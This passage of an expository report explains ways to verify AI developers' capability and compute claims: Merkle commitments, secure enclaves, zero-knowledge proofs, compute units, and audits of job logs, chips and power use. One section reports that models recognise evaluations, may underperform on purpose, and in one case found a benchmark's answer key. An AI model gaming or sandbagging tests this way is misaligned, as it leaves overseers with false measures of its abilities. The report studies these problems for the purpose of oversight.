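The developer does not have to reveal every output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a single fingerprint can cover a large body of data and still let its owner open chosen parts. The usual method is a Merkle tree, in which the developer fingerprints each output, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. For an audit of 4,000 outputs, the developer would publish that last fingerprint before the auditor drew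 a random sample. It would then supply each sampled output with 12 other fingerprints, from which the auditor could recompute the published one. If the developer had substituted a different output, the recomputed fingerprint would not match.

Fingerprints do not prove where a file came from. In the third step, the developer could run a different model, let its staff edit the outputs, or run the test twenty times and fingerprint only the best set. A short deadline makes these harder but not impossible.

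### Running the test inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can establish which model produced the outputs. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, of what software the enclave has loaded.

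*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the tasks to the developer. First, the enclave attests to its software and to a newly created encryption key. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then use the key to send in the model and the test. The auditor's code runs the test inside the enclave and produces a single overall result. The enclave then signs a statement linking the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the tasks, and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later offers the model from an enclave, customers can check that it has the same fingerprint.

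The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for the same processing without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 is the ratio between the two set-ups without an enclave. To fit into memory, the model also had to use less precise numbers, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test instead of 58.9%. The signed result described this compressed model, so readers interested in the original would have to allow for the difference.

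Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a slowdown of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 GPUs with their security features switched on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found only 1% to 3% on the newer B200, though standard software without careful configuration lost 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but the earlier paper also found a small slowdown. Signing each output separately would add overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids this by combining many records in a Merkle tree and signing the whole batch once.

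The remaining problem is mostly that everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the tasks.

Enclaves also suit some tests better than others. A multiple-choice exam is easy to run in one because the grader can run inside too. Proofs that need human referees have to leave the enclave with a signed fingerprint, and readers then have to trust the experts' verdicts. An agent that searches the web or exchanges messages with thousands of others is harder still to test, since an attestation covers only what happens inside protected machines. A valid signature also doesn't rule out earlier runs with worse results, so the public log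 has to record every test that starts, including those that never finish. The same hardware could also sign compute records.

### Proving the evaluation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It is a short piece of data showing that someone carried out a specific computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. In an AI test, the private input is the model's weights, and the proof shows that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output from a given question.

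South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this for many kinds of model, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software translates a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. The developer runs the model normally on each question, then generates a proof that the question, the answer and the secret weights satisfy all the conditions. The developer publishes the proofs, which all contain the same fingerprint of the weights, and anyone can check them and add up the score. An extra proof can cover the scoring, so that the developer reveals only the total. Customers can later demand a proof that a particular answer came from the same model.

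Checking such a proof took less than three seconds in all their examples, but producing one took 46 minutes for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. Each token that the model writes needs its own proof. Later systems are much faster. The last three rows of the table come from the review by Xia and colleagues, who warn that differences in hardware and security make such figures hard to compare.

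| System | Parameters in the model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | 124 million | One minute for up to 174 tokens |
| Attestable | 31 billion | One second for 53 tokens |

The last figure comes from the vendor's blog. As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. If the vendor is right, short tests of mid-sized models are now practical, though long ones are not yet routine. At 53 tokens a second, proving the 130 billion tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result would take one GPU 78 years, or 1,000 GPUs about a month, and OpenAI's model was probably much larger.

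A faster approach is to check only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer fingerprints all the intermediate values in a run, then reveals a few of them so that a verifier can check that they are consistent with each other. For a model with 7 billion parameters, fingerprinting took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. This approach gives weaker assurance, because a small deviation may lie outside the part that the verifier checks.

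Even a complete proof does not establish the quality of the test. South and colleagues note that a company could publish the fingerprint of a secret benchmark and prove that each new model does better on it, but they concede that a score on questions nobody else has seen is uninformative by itself. The proof also identifies the model only by its fingerprint. In *NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves each layer of a model separately, the verifier therefore has to compare the fingerprint with the one the developer has announced for the named model. Otherwise, the developer could prove a genuine result for a different model.

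### When a model recognizes the test

All these methods establish how a model performed on a test, but models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations and which came from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series scored highest.

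*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. One study found little effect on benchmark behavior, while others found that models behave more safely when they reason that someone is testing them. If a model deliberately does badly on a capability test, the developer's score and the outsider's may agree and both be too low. Recognizing a test can also lead to inflated scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found the answer key. An outsider who reran that test with the same tools could get the same inflated score.

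## What a compute figure measures

Anyone who reruns a test has to know how much compute the developer used, and low compute use is often part of the claim. In 2026, OpenAI reported the compute for its mathematical work in dollars for ten results in August, in tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof in September, and in hours of ChatGPT Pro for the October release. Nobody outside the company can reliably convert between these units, because the conversion depends on model details that OpenAI has not published.

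### Six quantities with one name

The basic unit of compute is the operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer uses many operations to train a model and more each time the model answers a question.

| Quantity | What it counts | What an outsider needs to convert it into operations |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | Arithmetic used to create the model | Nothing |
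| Operations in answering | Arithmetic used to produce outputs | Nothing |
| Chip-hours | Time for which chips were running or reserved | The chips' peak speed and how much of it the work used |
| Tokens | Text the model read or wrote | The model's size and design, and the length of the text it had to keep in view |
| Price at public rates | What a customer would have paid | The number of tokens of each kind, then the same details as for tokens |
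| Hours of a consumer product | Time the product spends on requests | The model's speed and size, and how many copies work at once |

The last unit, hours of a Pro product, is the vaguest. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computing, so one Pro hour can contain several hours of work by the model. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, one copy writes 540,000 tokens in three hours, while eight copies working in parallel write 4.3 million. OpenAI's October average of three hours could describe either case. ChatGPT Pro customers also couldn't use the model behind the October results, so OpenAI must have converted that model's compute into Pro hours somehow.

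### Estimating the operations

There are two common ways to estimate the operations in a training run. The first starts from the model. To process one token, a standard dense model uses each of its parameters (the numbers that training sets) in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens,

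training operations ≈ 6*ND*.

Training a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters, would take about 3.1 × 10^25 operations for 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* should count only the parameters used. The formula misses much of the compute in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many outputs for each adjustment to its parameters.

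The second estimate starts from the hardware:

training operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization. The total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the same as for the model above. At 30% utilization it would be 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50%, 3.9 × 10^25.

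Developers occasionally publish enough for a rough estimate of training compute. OpenAI said that training its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI puts the cloud price of an H100 at $1.50 to $3 an hour, so renting the chips would have cost $3.2 million to $6.3 million.

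When a developer doesn't disclose a figure, the uncertainties in an outside estimate multiply. Epoch could only narrow the duration of one OpenAI training run to between 90 and 165 days. Combined with the range of prices, this makes the highest cost estimate 3.7 times the lowest, even if the number of chips is known exactly.

A dense model with *N* parameters uses only about 2*N* operations per token when answering, because its parameters don't have to be adjusted. If the invented model with 300 billion parameters generated 130 billion tokens, as many as the agents generated for the Navier–Stokes proof, it would use about 8 × 10^22 operations, or one four-hundredth of its training compute. Processing long texts would add to this, possibly a lot.

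### What the figure includes

Two developers that use the same unit may still count different work. The narrowest figure covers only the run that found the answer. Wider figures add failed runs on the same problem, then attempts at problems the model never solved, grading, write-up and formalization. The widest also includes training the model. The table compares OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with the company's Navier–Stokes announcement.

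| Work | Ten results, August 2026 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the published solutions | About $2,000 in tokens | About 130 billion output tokens |
| Work on other problems | No figure | About 170 billion output tokens |
| Write-up | People and the model did it afterward; no figure | No figure |
| Formalization | The model did it afterward; no figure | 17 hours of GPT-6 Astra; no token count |
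| Training the model | No figure | No figure |

Whether a compute figure should include training depends on its purpose. A university that wants to use an existing model on its own problems needs to know only the compute used to produce answers. Someone who wants to know what it takes to create such a model has to count training too, including the work that came before the final run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute probably went into experiments and unreleased models. Attributing all of this to ten theorems would be unreasonable, since the same model also serves millions of customers. Reporting training separately is clearer than dividing it among results by an arbitrary rule.

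AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, asks for the "estimated cost of computation" of each result but doesn't specify a unit or what the estimate should include. It also asks how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, but not how much the company spent on them. A developer could meet both requests without giving outsiders enough information to calculate the cost per success.

### Cost per attempt and cost per success

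A cheap attempt can still mean an expensive success. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, a successful attempt costs *s* on average and a failed one costs *f*, then

cost per success = *s* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the October release, 372 result families came from roughly 4,000 problems, or almost ten unsuccessful problems per family. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used on the unsuccessful ones. The table illustrates the effect of different amounts of compute per failure, assuming one attempt per problem and three Pro hours per family.

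| Average failed attempt | Cost per result family |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 13 hours |
| 3 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 hours | 101 hours |

Failed attempts may cost at least as much as successful ones. In Epoch AI's benchmark run on the Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost about $294 on average against a cap of $300, so most failed attempts must have used nearly their whole budget. OpenAI, however, may have stopped hopeless attempts sooner.

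Even the three-hour average is less precise than it looks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it applies to results from one fixed procedure, with two exceptions: the work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. If the average excludes these, it may exclude some of the results that took the most compute. It is also unclear whether a "result" is a family or a manuscript. If the 722 manuscripts took three hours each, the published work alone took almost six hours per family.

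### Ten results for about $2,000

In August, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. OpenAI estimated that searching for the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's API rates, which are what developers pay to use the model from their own software. Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares the announcement's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took this as the cost of each problem. But OpenAI's estimate covered the "total number of tokens" for all ten, or about $200 each on average.

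In September, OpenAI listed Sol at $20 per million output tokens. At that rate, $2,000 buys at most 100 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents generated about 1,300 times as many output tokens for a single problem.

The total covers only the search for these ten solutions. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried, but in a post that thezvi quotes, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that it had tried other major problems without success and said it had not spent much on each. If, for example, OpenAI had spent $200 on each of 100 problems, it would have spent $20,000 in all, or $2,000 for each of the ten solutions. Willison's figure would then happen to be correct as a cost per success.

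Knowing which problems a model can solve also saves money. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge ran Claude Fable on the same ten problems and had solutions to five within 24 hours. He reported using a generic prompt and no internet access. But OpenAI had already shown that AI could solve these problems, so Alpöge did not have to spend anything on finding suitable ones. His result suggests that the low cost was not unique to Astra, but he could have learned more about the cost of discovery by running Fable on OpenAI's full list, including the failures.

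### What the Navier–Stokes proof cost

OpenAI did not state the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in its announcement, but press reports gave several figures. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that, according to company representatives at a news conference, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

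These figures may be compatible, since the lower estimates may cover Navier–Stokes alone and the higher one the whole effort. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. The model that ran them has no public price, but at Astra's rate of $50 per million output tokens, those totals would cost about $6.5 million and $15 million.

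However, OpenAI has not published its calculation, and the match could be a coincidence. The estimates could also refer to the same work, if "several million" is the company's own expense and $15 million is the retail price. Both calculations leave out the text that the agents read, which customers also pay for.

Either boundary is defensible. A mathematician who already knew that Navier–Stokes was the right target might need only the smaller amount of compute. OpenAI did not know this at the start, so it launched agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. It moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes after about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. It then gave the Euler solution to the other agents. Some of the compute used outside Navier–Stokes therefore contributed to the proof.

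An outsider can at least check whether the token count is plausible. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, 130 billion tokens is 41 tokens per second for each agent. If they all joined only after the Euler result and worked for the last 38 hours, the rate is 95 tokens per second. Both are ordinary speeds for a large model, so OpenAI's published figures are roughly consistent with one another, though they could all be wrong in the same direction.

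### Why price is a weak measure of computation

Price is a convenient unit because readers understand it and customers can compare it across companies, but the same text from the same model can have several prices. CloudZero (2026) reports that OpenAI charges half Astra's standard rate for Batch and Flex, and double that rate for Fast mode. The table shows the price of 130 billion output tokens at Astra's three rates and at OpenAI's listed standard rates for two cheaper models.

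| Rate | Price per million output tokens | Price of 130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $1.3 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $2.6 million |
| Astra, Batch or Flex | $25 | $3.3 million |
| Astra, standard | $50 | $6.5 million |
| Astra, Fast mode | $100 | $13 million |

OpenAI's August figure depended on the choice of rates, because OpenAI priced Astra's tokens at the rates for another model, Sol. Astra went on sale on September 3 at 2.5 times Sol's rates for input, cached input and output. If Sol's rates were the same in August, the ten results would have cost about $5,000 at Astra's own rates, for the same computation. Sol's rates could also change, since according to eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026), they were a promotional offer that OpenAI had promised to keep until at least November 21.

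The bill depends as much on the mix of tokens as on the rate. Astra charges $1 per million tokens for cached input, which is input the model has recently processed and stored. That is a fiftieth of the output rate. A request with 200,000 cached input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 30 cents, or about $1.50 per million tokens. Agents that reread a long project at every step tend to have bills like this. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran about 100 coding agents for a month and used 603 billion tokens. They cost $1.3 million, or $2.16 per million tokens. That is more than four times as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, for a fifth of the price calculated above, probably because most of Steinberger's tokens were input.

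Prices also include whatever profit or loss the company chooses to make. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship model, and spent $4 billion on the computing that ran its models. The revenue includes subscriptions, and the computing also served people who paid nothing, so API prices were not necessarily one and a half times the computing cost. Without a reliable figure for the markup, an outsider can't reliably work out the computing cost from the price.

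OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. This is sensible advice for buyers, who do not care how many operations a good answer takes. Using that price to verify claims brings back the earlier difficulties, because someone has to decide which tasks count as completed and whether the price includes failed attempts.

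### OpenAI's figures for its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI applied several of these units to its own staff. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) said that "according to our measurements" the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

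By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI does not pay itself API prices, so these figures are token counts converted to dollars. If the company halved its API prices, the $600 figure would fall to $300 for the same work. The number of tokens that $600 buys also depends on the rate used, from 12 million at Astra's output rate to about 280 million at Steinberger's average.

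OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how long agents run. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including time from helpers that other agents started. Three agents that each spend eight hours on the same failed approach add three workdays to the total.

A third set of figures covers GPU allocation. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra on August 7, the allocation to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been allocated about a quarter of the GPUs and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that researchers moved their computing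 to other models. However, the figures measure only which projects had the GPUs, not whether the GPUs were in use.

OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary and notes that researchers ran more experiments in a period when the available compute also grew significantly, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

Agents' success rate on researchers' tasks is the evidence closest to the definition of a research intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success on tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The charts exclude sessions whose outcome the classifier found uncertain, and OpenAI does not give the number of these sessions in the captions. Without that number, a reader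 cannot calculate worst-case bounds on the success rates, however precisely OpenAI measured the compute.

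## Auditing compute records

To check a developer's compute figure, an auditor needs the developer's compute record, a log of which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and for what purpose. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm both that the developer used the logged compute as it claims and that it has no compute outside the log. The second check is needed because an accurate log could still omit half of the developer's chips.

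*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for auditing compute records. Its purpose is to let AI companies prove that they have slowed development by moving chips from research to other work, such as serving customers. An auditor could use the same records to check how much compute a particular result took, but the records would need to be much more detailed.

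### From job log to published totals

The company first logs the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. The rest of each entry depends on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | What else the log contains |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The person responsible, the code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the data feeds into training, and usually a transcript |
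| Internal use of models | The same details, plus links to any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The person responsible, the model, the number of tokens, usually a transcript, and links to the jobs monitored |

The links between jobs are especially useful for checking a capability claim. With a log like this, an auditor could trace the job that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof back to whatever launched it, then find the other agents launched for the same purpose, including those that failed.

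The company then converts all chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish their conversion ratios. The right ratio depends on the job, because a newer chip may be 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data.

Some existing logs lack the information needed to convert GPU-hours to a common unit such as H100-hours. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a usage report for one of the university's computing clusters, gives a total of 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date. It warns that the accounting software records that a job used a GPU but not which model. If a cluster contained both H100s and chips 2.5 times as fast, 1,000 logged GPU-hours could equal anywhere from 1,000 to 2,500 H100-hours.

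Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen mainly distinguish work that makes AI more capable from everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, generating or filtering data, and running experiments to improve algorithms. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. They concede that the distinction is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. The company also estimates its idle computing, such as spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

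Finally, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 21% to serving customers, and 4% each to safeguards and other research, while 7% is idle. The report would also give an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, weighted by the computing each used. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish all this where false statements carry penalties, ideally in financial disclosures.

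### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They argue that more auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not measured in an actual audit, and it assumes that companies adopt the extra measures and that they work as intended.

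Two of the weaknesses that most worry Dean and Larsen can arise without deliberate deception. A company may use someone else's computing power that doesn't appear in its own log, or it may label capabilities research as something else. When only one category of work has a limit, staff tend to assign borderline work to another. Executives could also lie, or employees could hide work from them.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the claim. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of computing to 20%, including the customer data the company trains on. An error of six percentage points would not obscure a change that large.

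A single result uses much less computing than the company as a whole. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, a model with 300 billion parameters would need about 54,000 H100-hours to write the 130 billion tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A fleet of 100,000 H100s provides 33.6 million hours in two weeks, so writing those tokens would use 0.16% of the fleet's time, or 0.65% at a tenth of peak speed. An auditor cannot confirm a figure that small from company-wide totals with a 6% error, and so has to trace the individual jobs.

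### When a classifier labels the jobs

A large developer runs too many jobs for people to read every record. If the developer uses its own AI model to sort the records, its compute figure depends on an internal grader, as a self-graded test score does.

Even a very accurate classifier can make a compute claim badly wrong. In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that a set of proofs took 200,000 H100-hours, and its classifier labels another 15 million hours as unrelated research. If 1% of those 15 million hours went to failed attempts at the same problems, the true figure is 350,000 hours, and the developer's figure is 43% too low.

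The auditor can estimate such errors by checking a random sample of jobs, drawn in proportion to their chip-hours. A simple random sample would consist mostly of small jobs and could easily miss a mislabeled training run that used a million chip-hours. In the proportional sample, the share of draws that are mislabeled estimates the share of chip-hours that are mislabeled. If 299 draws turn up no mistakes, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of chip-hours are mislabeled. The auditor should also check the largest jobs individually.

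The people who check the labels should not see the classifier's verdicts. They also need more than the job's description, since the employee or agent who wrote it could mislead both them and the classifier. Code, datasets and links to other jobs are better evidence. Some customers' jobs are harder to classify because the company has agreed not to keep transcripts.

Some jobs will remain unclear, such as when one run served several projects. If the developer in the example had another 60,000 hours of such jobs, it should report between 200,000 and 260,000 hours, before any correction for classifier errors. Leaving out the unclear jobs would make the result appear to have required less compute.

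### Subtracting the log from the fleet

An auditor can look for missing jobs by comparing the log with the total capacity of the developer's chips. The table shows two weeks at an invented company with 60,000 H100s and 16,000 newer chips, each counted as 2.5 H100s.

| Item | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents over 336 hours | 33.6 |
| Jobs in the log | 29.0 |
| Idle time supported by other records, such as repair reports | 3.0 |
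| Unexplained remainder | 1.6 |

The remainder, 4.8% of capacity, may have an innocent explanation, such as crashed jobs that never reached the log or short gaps between jobs. But the auditor cannot rule out undisclosed work small enough to fit within it.

At 40% of peak speed, 1.6 million H100-hours amount to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. If the same remainder appeared every two weeks, the company could hide a training run of 10^25 operations in it over about two months. A single two-week remainder is almost 30 times the size of the 54,000-hour search for a proof. The auditor could therefore confirm roughly how the company divides its computing, but not that it made only the attempts it reported.

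The auditor should reconcile each type of chip separately before converting the hours, because otherwise an error for one type could cancel out an error for another. A small remainder is also no evidence that the developer listed every chip in the inventory, since unlisted chips and their jobs don't appear in the calculation. To check for unlisted chips, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company.

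### Chips, invoices and electricity

The chip supply chain is one source of such evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an international directory of who owns each specialized AI chip. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training, so inspectors could count chips at the factory and track them to their owners. They would then visit data centers and check the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips.

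In Shavit's design, each chip also saves a copy of the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days, along with a fingerprint for inspectors. A training run of 10^25 operations spread over a year would occupy about 315 H100s at full speed, or 0.3% of a company's fleet of 100,000. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 of the company's chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimated that checking ten million faster chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

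Cloud invoices are easier to obtain than some other compute records. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic has made commitments of about $161 billion involving Broadcom, $121 billion involving Google, up to $120.5 billion involving SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion involving Amazon. An auditor could ask such suppliers how many chips they provided and when, then compare the answers with the developer's inventory.

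Spending alone is a poor substitute for those details. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above its long-term rates. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI gives for an H100, $5 billion would buy 1.7 to 3.3 billion chip-hours.

Electricity bills can reveal an undeclared data center or a large number of undeclared chips, but they are a weak measure of computation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes training a language model on 48 H100s. The chips drew about half their maximum power on average but ran at about 5% of their peak speed. Standard optimized software reached 27% on the same cluster.

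More detailed power measurements can indicate what kind of job is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a fast probe to a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as inference.

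Power monitoring is less reliable for a whole data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five kinds of load that were not training. Every rule classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. An auditor can therefore use power readings to decide where to look, but not to establish what a job was for.

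### Rerunning a stretch of training

To check that a logged training run really happened, an auditor can repeat a small part of it. Shavit adapted this idea from a method that Jia and colleagues had published in 2021. The developer keeps the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. It commits to these records by giving the auditor their fingerprints. The auditor then picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one, and repeats the training steps in between. If *W* is the later checkpoint and *W*′ is the auditor's result, the stretch passes when

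‖*W*′ − *W*‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small tolerance. The work takes place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the auditor never has to see the raw data or weights.

The tolerance is necessary because, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, an honest rerun may not reproduce the original exactly. Computers round after each operation, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. Such differences accumulate over a long run. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two complete runs from different random starting points produce different but equally valid models, so only short stretches from a fixed starting point are comparable.

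A tolerance can also let false records pass. Shavit noted that researchers had found ways to defeat the original method and left a secure and efficient version as an open problem.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can replay any training step of their model, Open-1B, on one ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. They published the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. But training cost about five times as much as with optimized software, for a model with only 1.6 billion parameters.

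Sampling suits compute claims because a developer that greatly overstated its training compute would have to invent many steps. If 59 randomly chosen stretches of the training run all match the records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the stretches are false. Finding a hidden backdoor is much harder, since a developer can insert one with only a few training examples. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run.

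Rerunning parts of a recorded run cannot reveal another run that the developer left out. It therefore guards better against invented compute than hidden compute, and a developer that wants to appear to have used little compute has a reason to hide some. For results such as OpenAI's mathematical proofs, the auditor would also have to check the compute the model used to produce its answers. *Hawkeye* notes that the same model can give different answers on different GPUs, even with the same input and random seed, so these reruns need to allow for some differences too.

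### What has been tried on real developers

A 2020 report that OpenAI helped write recommended that at least one AI lab measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and publish what it learned. No leading developer appears to have given an outside auditor access to its full job log and published the result.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch comes closest to a published split of compute by use. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. These figures are in dollars, so an hour on a chip rented short-term at a high price counts for more than an hour on the same chip under a long contract. An auditor also cannot use them to work out what any one result cost.

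| Method | Furthest use so far |
|---|---|
| Job log with classification and outside audit | A proposal by Dean and Larsen |
| Split of computing costs by purpose | Anthropic's financial filing |
| Chip directory with random inspections | A proposal by Shavit |
| Identifying jobs from power use | Laboratory tests, including one on a single GPU |
| Replaying training steps | Gensyn's small Open-1B model |

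*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that chips that save snapshots of model weights were one to five years away. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy. These assessments apply mainly to treaties between rival countries, where each side has to assume that the other may cheat. An audit of a cooperative company could start with its existing logs and invoices.

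### What the law requires

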